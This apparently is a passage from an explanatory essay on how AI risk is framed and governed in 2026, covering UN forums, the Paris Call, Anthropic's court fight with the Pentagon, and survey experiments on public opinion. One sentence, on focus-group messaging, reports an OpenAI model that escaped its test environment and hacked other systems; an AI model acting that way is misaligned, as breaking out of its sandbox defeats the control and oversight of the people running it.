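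Human security would give those families a say. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar case for states in November, saying that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). But governments usually speak for their countries. Eritrea has not held a national election since it became independent in 1993, so its ambassador may not want what patients in its clinics want. Charities can speak for the patients, but the patients didn't choose them either. The landmine campaigners partly solved this problem by presenting evidence from survivors and surgeons' records, which anyone could examine. This is harder with AI because victims often don't know that a program was involved.

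### Who was in the room in 2026

Governments, companies and the UN created or used several forums on AI in 2026.

| Forum | Who took part | Who stayed out or objected | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | The US and Paraguay voted against appointing them | Publishes assessments |
| Global Dialogue, Geneva, July | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society | Open to every government, but military AI is off the agenda | Discussion only |
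| Security Council meeting, September | Council members and three AI company leaders | The US opposed new global governance | Can bind all UN members, but five states have a veto |
| Paris Call, November | Nine states and nine companies on the longer list of states | The US, China, Google and Meta | Voluntary promises |
| Security Council debate, November | Council members and other governments | Companies and affected people have no vote, nor do states outside the Council | The same as in September |

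The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closest to a body that chooses its members for their expertise. Its co-chairs are the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Its preliminary report covers both extreme and everyday harms. The panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" (Global Issues, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, 2026) and presented evidence of human rights violations and growing harm to women and children (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). Hickok and colleagues praise the panel, though their own organization had proposed a similar body. The panel can't compel companies to hand over test results, so it depends heavily on what they choose to publish.

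The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on July 6–7, with co-chairs from Estonia and El Salvador. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, said that developing countries feared they might never catch up.

The agenda in Geneva was close to UNDP's idea of human security. Guterres asked countries to adopt a child safety pledge that would have companies test any AI system children can use, with independent oversight, and connect children in distress to a person. He also asked for cheaper access for poor countries and for data centers to run on renewable energy by 2030. None of this is binding. The General Assembly also limited the panel and the Dialogue to nonmilitary uses, so neither can take up a case like Minab. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

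### Company leaders at the Security Council

On September 21, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France didn't sign, but two days later it convened a Security Council meeting where Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, spoke. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons and to set common standards for testing, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Altman asked for fast incident reports and said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

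Executives rarely ask for limits on their own products, which makes their warning more credible. But both companies released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace. Large companies can also afford safety tests that would ruin a small competitor. They know things about their systems that no government knows. This gives them standing as witnesses, but it isn't a good reason to let them write the rules.

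The governments disagreed about who should govern advanced AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards and promised to put AI at the center of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the danger was no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against cliques that force countries to take sides. He argued for open-source models, which would give other countries access to AI but no say in how Chinese companies build it.

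The Security Council is the only one of these forums that can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto any binding measure there. Its legal power over AI is therefore mostly theoretical until both want a rule.

### From Paris to Barbados

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call on November 9. Several versions exist. The first list of signatories, in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits the word.

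The companies that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' known risks and to keep a way to shut them down, even during training. They also promised to support outside testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared risk limits, and that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion although the US didn't sign.

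Of the four civil society groups on the Canadian list, three work on AI safety and the fourth is a French foreign policy institute. No union, patients' group or organization of people harmed by AI signed. The text says the law should protect "the interests of those affected", including across borders, but one reason it gives is legal certainty for AI companies. An advocate of human security would object that the text calls for protecting affected people, but they had no part in writing it.

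An earlier Paris declaration, from February 2025, was broader, and China signed it, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. The United States reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, and Britain refused to sign partly because it contained too little on national security. In 2026 Britain signed a text that named cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but China was not among the signatories. Governments may be finding it hard to write one text that satisfies both the human security and national security frames, though two declarations are too few to be sure, and the second is still open for signature.

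Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Barbados, which has about 280,000 people and no leading AI company, hosted a summit on AI safety. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants wanted international support for keeping the most advanced models under human control and proposed regional pools of AI chips that poor countries could share. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The Paris text does not promise any computing power. Bringing in different participants seems to change the requests made at a summit, though apparently not yet the results.

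At the Barbados summit, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. In September, he had called protecting citizens the first responsibility of any government, but warned that isolated and unverifiable pauses would not work, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He cannot make governments negotiate, and he leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will be in office when the deadline arrives.

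The next day he told the Security Council that AI was a question of power, and that most states had had little say in the technology, Xinhua reports. He wanted to hold AI companies accountable, as governments do with the makers of aircraft and medicines. India, which has no seat on the Council this year and so could speak but not vote, called for human oversight of AI in war, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). The Council also has a new informal expert group on technology, which first met on November 18, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group can brief Council members, but it can't impose anything on a company.

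### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies fit neither frame well. In the national security frame, a company is a contractor that supplies what the government orders, but AI companies decide what their models will refuse to do and know the models better than their customers do. In the human security frame, a company is usually a source of harm, but a company's refusal may also protect people from their own government. President Trump's voluntary accord with the industry does not address what standing companies should have.

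The dispute over who may govern advanced AI led to a lawsuit in 2026. Anthropic, a Defense Department contractor, opposed the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation more typically given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the administration also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

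The Pentagon had issued two parallel designations, so the dispute went to two courts:

1. **August 27:** Judge Rita Lin in California called the measures "illegal and baseless", as ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. She found no meaningful threat to national security and described the designation as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her order permanently blocks the measures she reviewed but lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude.
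2. **September 25:** A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.
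3. **October 13:** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* adds the company's warning that other firms could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

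The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under one designation, while Lin's order blocks the other.

The Pentagon has a serious argument about standing. Voters choose the people who command the armed forces, but they didn't elect Amodei. A general also can't plan an operation around software that may refuse an order halfway through. Aschenbrenner distrusts control by chief executives for much the same reason.

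That argument justifies the government buying from someone else, but it is a much weaker justification for telling other companies to avoid Anthropic. Lin's distinction is sensible because under it the government keeps control of its weapons and the company can still refuse. Punishing a company for refusing would discourage the next one from doing so, even if the request were illegal.

An advocate of human security would welcome Anthropic's limits but would not rely on them. The surveillance limit protects Americans but not, for example, a journalist in another country. Anthropic's managers could also decide to drop either limit, and the people the limits protect had no part in writing them. A law would protect Americans from mass surveillance much more reliably than a supplier's terms of use.

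### When protecting people means invading their country

Critics of human security complain that it is vague about who speaks for whom. Their more serious complaint is that once a state's treatment of its own people becomes everyone's concern, strong states can use that treatment as a reason to attack weak ones.

The complaint is mainly about the responsibility to protect. Canada, which was also promoting human security, set up the commission that introduced the phrase in 2001. In 2005 the UN's members accepted that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly fails to do so, others may act through the Security Council, by force if necessary.

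Libya was the main test. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation. Ten members voted in favor and five abstained, including Russia, China and India. NATO aircraft stopped the advance, then kept bombing until the rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi that October. Years of civil war followed. In 2016 a committee of the British Parliament concluded that the threat to civilians had been overstated and that a limited mission had drifted into regime change. Nobody can know how many people would have died in Benghazi without the bombing. After Libya, Russia and China were much less willing to trust such a mandate.

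A similar misuse is easy to imagine with AI. A powerful government could announce that a data center in a small country endangered people everywhere, and destroy it. It would be far less likely to bomb one in China. The people living near the data center in the small country would have had no say in the attack, although it was supposedly for their protection.

The General Assembly answered the complaint in Resolution 66/290, adopted 18 months after the Council's vote on Libya. The resolution rules out force and separates human security from the responsibility to protect, so someone who accepts it can't cite human security as a reason to bomb a data center.

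The reply has some merit, but the resolution doesn't restrain the Security Council, and its rule that governments must request help doesn't protect people whose own government is the threat. Advocates can partly make up for this by giving outsiders a role that involves no force, such as publishing evidence of abuses or paying for victims' lawyers. The national security framing is no safer, since the invasion of Iraq and the proposals to sabotage rivals' AI projects both relied on it for justification.

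### Secret decisions

The matching complaint about national security is that people can't challenge secret decisions. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations had no standing to challenge a surveillance law because they couldn't prove that the government would intercept their messages. The government kept secret the information they might have used to prove it.

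Defenders of secrecy reply that secret work can still be supervised, since legislators on intelligence committees and judges with access to secret files can examine what the public can't. They also argue that some knowledge is too dangerous to publish, such as the details of a test of whether an AI model can help design a nuclear weapon.

The National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records shows the limits of secret oversight. Judges on a secret court approved the program repeatedly for years, and the congressional intelligence committees knew about it. The public learned of it only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked the documents. An official oversight board then found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized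 the program, and after two years of public debate, Congress voted to end it.

Secrecy is much easier to defend for technical details than for the rules on how agencies use AI. A government can hide how a model fails a weapons test and still publish what its agencies may do with AI, how often they do it and who checks them. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's designation in open court because it knew about it and could pay lawyers. But a traveler whom an AI system has put on a secret watch list may never find out why the airline won't let her board.

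## Whether the frame changes public support

Public support matters more for passing an AI law, which needs votes, than for running a secret watch list. If people support a policy more when they hear that it protects their country, hospital patients or humanity, officials have a practical reason to describe it that way. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed how officials and journalists describe AI, but not how the public responds. Measuring the public's response takes an experiment in which randomly assigned groups read different descriptions of the same danger and then answer the same questions. The most direct such experiment on AI dates from 2018.

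### An experiment on the arms race with China

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, report an experiment with 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three groups then read one further message each, and a control group read nothing more. All of them said how far they agreed with two statements:

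- The US should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this makes the arms race worse.
- The US should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of the race, even if it has to give up some of its advantages.

The survey's *Appendix B* gives the full messages and answers.

| Message (group size) | Content | Agreed on investment | Agreed on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
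| None (510) | | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist (505) | The US should invest much more to stay ahead of China; a security official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| Risks of an arms race (493) | Racing could cause catastrophic accidents; Elon Musk warns of a third world war | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| One common humanity (492) | The same warning about accidents; Stephen Hawking says AI could be a disaster for civilization, or do the world good | 49.7% | 51.2% |

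Zhang and Dafoe found one clear effect. The arms-race message reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. That figure is the relative drop in the mean score, which fell from about 0.61 to 0.45, a small change on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). People who said they didn't know were assigned the overall average, as *Appendix A* explains. The share who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent.

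The common-humanity message had little effect, but this is weak evidence that appeals to humanity don't work, because the experiment compared quotations from two famous men more than it compared two frames. The common-humanity and arms-race messages differed only in their closing quotations. The arms-race message quoted Musk warning about competition between nations, which bears directly on military spending, while the common-humanity message used a quotation from Hawking that ended hopefully.

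The groups were also small. Suppose about half of people agree with a statement, and a message changes that share by *d*. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experiment needs about this many people in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{d^2} \approx \frac{3.9}{d^2}$$

With 500 people per group, the smallest change the study would reliably detect is about 9 points. Comparing mean scores is somewhat more sensitive than comparing shares, but the study could still have missed a modest effect of the common-humanity message. It could also have found a false effect by chance. Testing three messages on two statements gives six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 26 percent chance that at least one looked significant.

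The nationalist message didn't raise support for military investment, perhaps because all participants, including the control group, had just read about an arms race with China and already had national security in mind. None of the messages presented AI as a human security issue, with patients or workers as the people to protect.

Many respondents also didn't treat cooperation with China and more military AI as opposites. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, so support for one policy barely predicted support for the other. Even after the arms-race message, the correlation was only −0.12, according to *Appendix C*.

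A better test would present one policy, such as safety checks on AI that finds software flaws, to four groups of people. Three groups would each get a different reason for the policy (protecting the country, protecting patients or protecting humanity), and the fourth would get no reason. Researchers would need more than 17,000 people to detect differences of 3 points among the groups.

### Newer tests of messages

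More recent research includes messages about individual people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last.

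This is encouraging for advocates of human security, since messages about jobs and children concern what happens to particular people. The weapons messages, which come closest to a national security frame, appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show how persuasive any of them is. Trippenbach and colleagues also wanted to know which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, not which would increase support for a particular law. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so even the strongest theme may not win many votes for AI rules.

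Campaigners may not have to choose a single frame. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who watched messages about AI risk. The story that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, before turning to catastrophe. Focus groups can help find such a story but can't show how many voters it would persuade.

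Arguments about existential risk can also persuade people who have time to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who had known less about the subject changed their minds more. However, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, which most people will never do.

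Two other experiments, neither of which used a security frame, show that a frame can affect what people want governments to do about AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that Americans who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment were less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. An older paper, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues), found more support for AI among people who read about "social progress" than among those who read about "Pandora's box".

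In December 2010, Teresa Myers and colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans news articles that presented climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to produce feelings consistent with support for action, such as hope. The security article may have angered people who already doubted climate change, the group that campaigners had hoped a security frame would win over. The experiment measured emotions rather than votes, and AI has no comparable group of longstanding doubters, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the word "security" will win over skeptics.

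### What people want from AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked a different question, which was what kind of AI rules people prefer. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, which works much like asking shoppers to choose between two phones that differ in price, size and battery life. Each respondent saw pairs of imaginary AI policies and picked one from each pair. The policies differed in three ways:

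- whether the aim was safety or innovation
- whether the government or technology companies were in charge
- whether the rules were national or international

A respondent might have to choose between international safety rules run by companies and national innovation rules run by the government. Researchers can't tell from one choice which feature mattered, because the policies differ in several ways. But a computer mixes the features at random, so over thousands of choices the other differences cancel out, and researchers can see how much each feature matters.

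People's strongest preference was for safety. They chose policies aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than policies aimed at innovation, roughly 56 percent of the time against 44. The preferences for government control and for international rules were only about a quarter as strong. People in five of the countries preferred international rules, but support was weakest in the two countries whose agreement would matter most. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The preference for safety was also weaker in China, where it could have been due to chance.

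These results show what people prefer, but they don't test whether a frame changes those preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the policy and gave everyone the same balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. They also asked separately about AI in workplaces, policing and war, and people preferred safety to innovation about equally strongly in all three. This is indirect evidence against the idea that a military setting makes people more willing to give up safety for faster progress, though the questions about war didn't mention losing to a particular rival.

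### American leadership and safety rules

Americans want their country to lead in AI, but how strongly they seem to want it depends on the question. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent rated its importance at 6 or higher out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that only 43 percent considered it extremely or very important, but another 34 percent considered it somewhat important, for a total of 77 percent. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a similar figure, 79 percent, from a Gallup survey.

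The same Gallup survey found that 80 percent would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and only 9 percent would cut them to go faster. Most Americans thus want both to lead in AI and to keep the rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) asked voters to choose between the two, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.

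Americans show some support for cooperation on AI, but it is easy to overstate. In Gallup's survey, 42 percent wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a few close allies and 14 percent alone. Respondents could not choose China as a partner. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, used the same RAND survey to find out whom Americans would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. Partnerships, either between countries or between government and business, were the most popular of the named options, ahead of the US government, but the most common single answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this answer as having no opinion, although some of these people may have distrusted every option.

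*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters that comes close to comparing a security wording with a plainer one. In the poll, 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release, while 59 percent supported federal national-security testing.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
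| National-security testing by the government | 56% | 65% |

The security version was less popular in both parties, and support fell more than twice as much among Democrats as among Republicans. That version also puts the government in charge of the tests, which may be why it lost support. The poll also used volunteers from online panels. Still, the poll provides no evidence that calling a safety test a national security measure makes it more popular, even among Republicans.

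### Fear of AI and support for military AI

Warning people about AI could increase their support for its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from advice on nonlethal tasks to weapons that kill without human control, which had the least support in every country. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use overall, though the researchers had expected them to oppose it. The researchers suggest that some respondents saw military AI as a strategic necessity, reasoning that if AI is dangerous, their own country should have it too.

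This is only an association. Someone who believes AI is very powerful may consider it both risky and useful to an army, without one belief causing the other. The result also differs from that of Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment, in which a warning reduced support for military investment. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of warning. Participants in the experiment read that the race itself could cause a catastrophe, whereas a general fear of AI doesn't imply that joining the race would make things better or worse.

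Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten American adults think foreign governments are at least somewhat likely to attack the country with AI in the next 20 years. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that, in the same Gallup research, 39 percent supported developing autonomous weapons, and support rose to 53 percent if other countries developed them first. That 14-point rise is much larger than any change in agreement in the 2018 experiment. But the question changed the hypothetical situation, not just its description, so the result suggests that a rival's actions may affect opinion more than an official's choice of words.

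### From public opinion to policy

Polls can show whether voters would tolerate a policy, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a government will adopt it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a survey of five Western countries in which people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. When voters pay little attention to an issue, officials and lobbyists have more freedom to decide it. A frame that persuades a congressional committee chair may then matter more than one that persuades a million voters, but none of these studies tested frames on officials.

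Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach to AI fits public preferences, including those of Americans, less well than the EU's or China's. Large majorities in favor of safety rules have therefore not been enough to produce them. This gap between public opinion and policy might close if more people chose candidates based on AI policy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, note that AI has not yet become a strongly polarizing issue. While that lasts, a frame may still win support from both parties. In China, where voters can't remove the government, public opinion has less direct influence, and some people may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

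Message experiments also measure reactions shortly after people read one message, usually with nobody arguing against it. In a real debate, voters would hear about Chinese weapons, lost jobs and human extinction from people who disagree with each other. A frame can also be popular even if its account of the danger is wrong, as happened before the invasion of Iraq.
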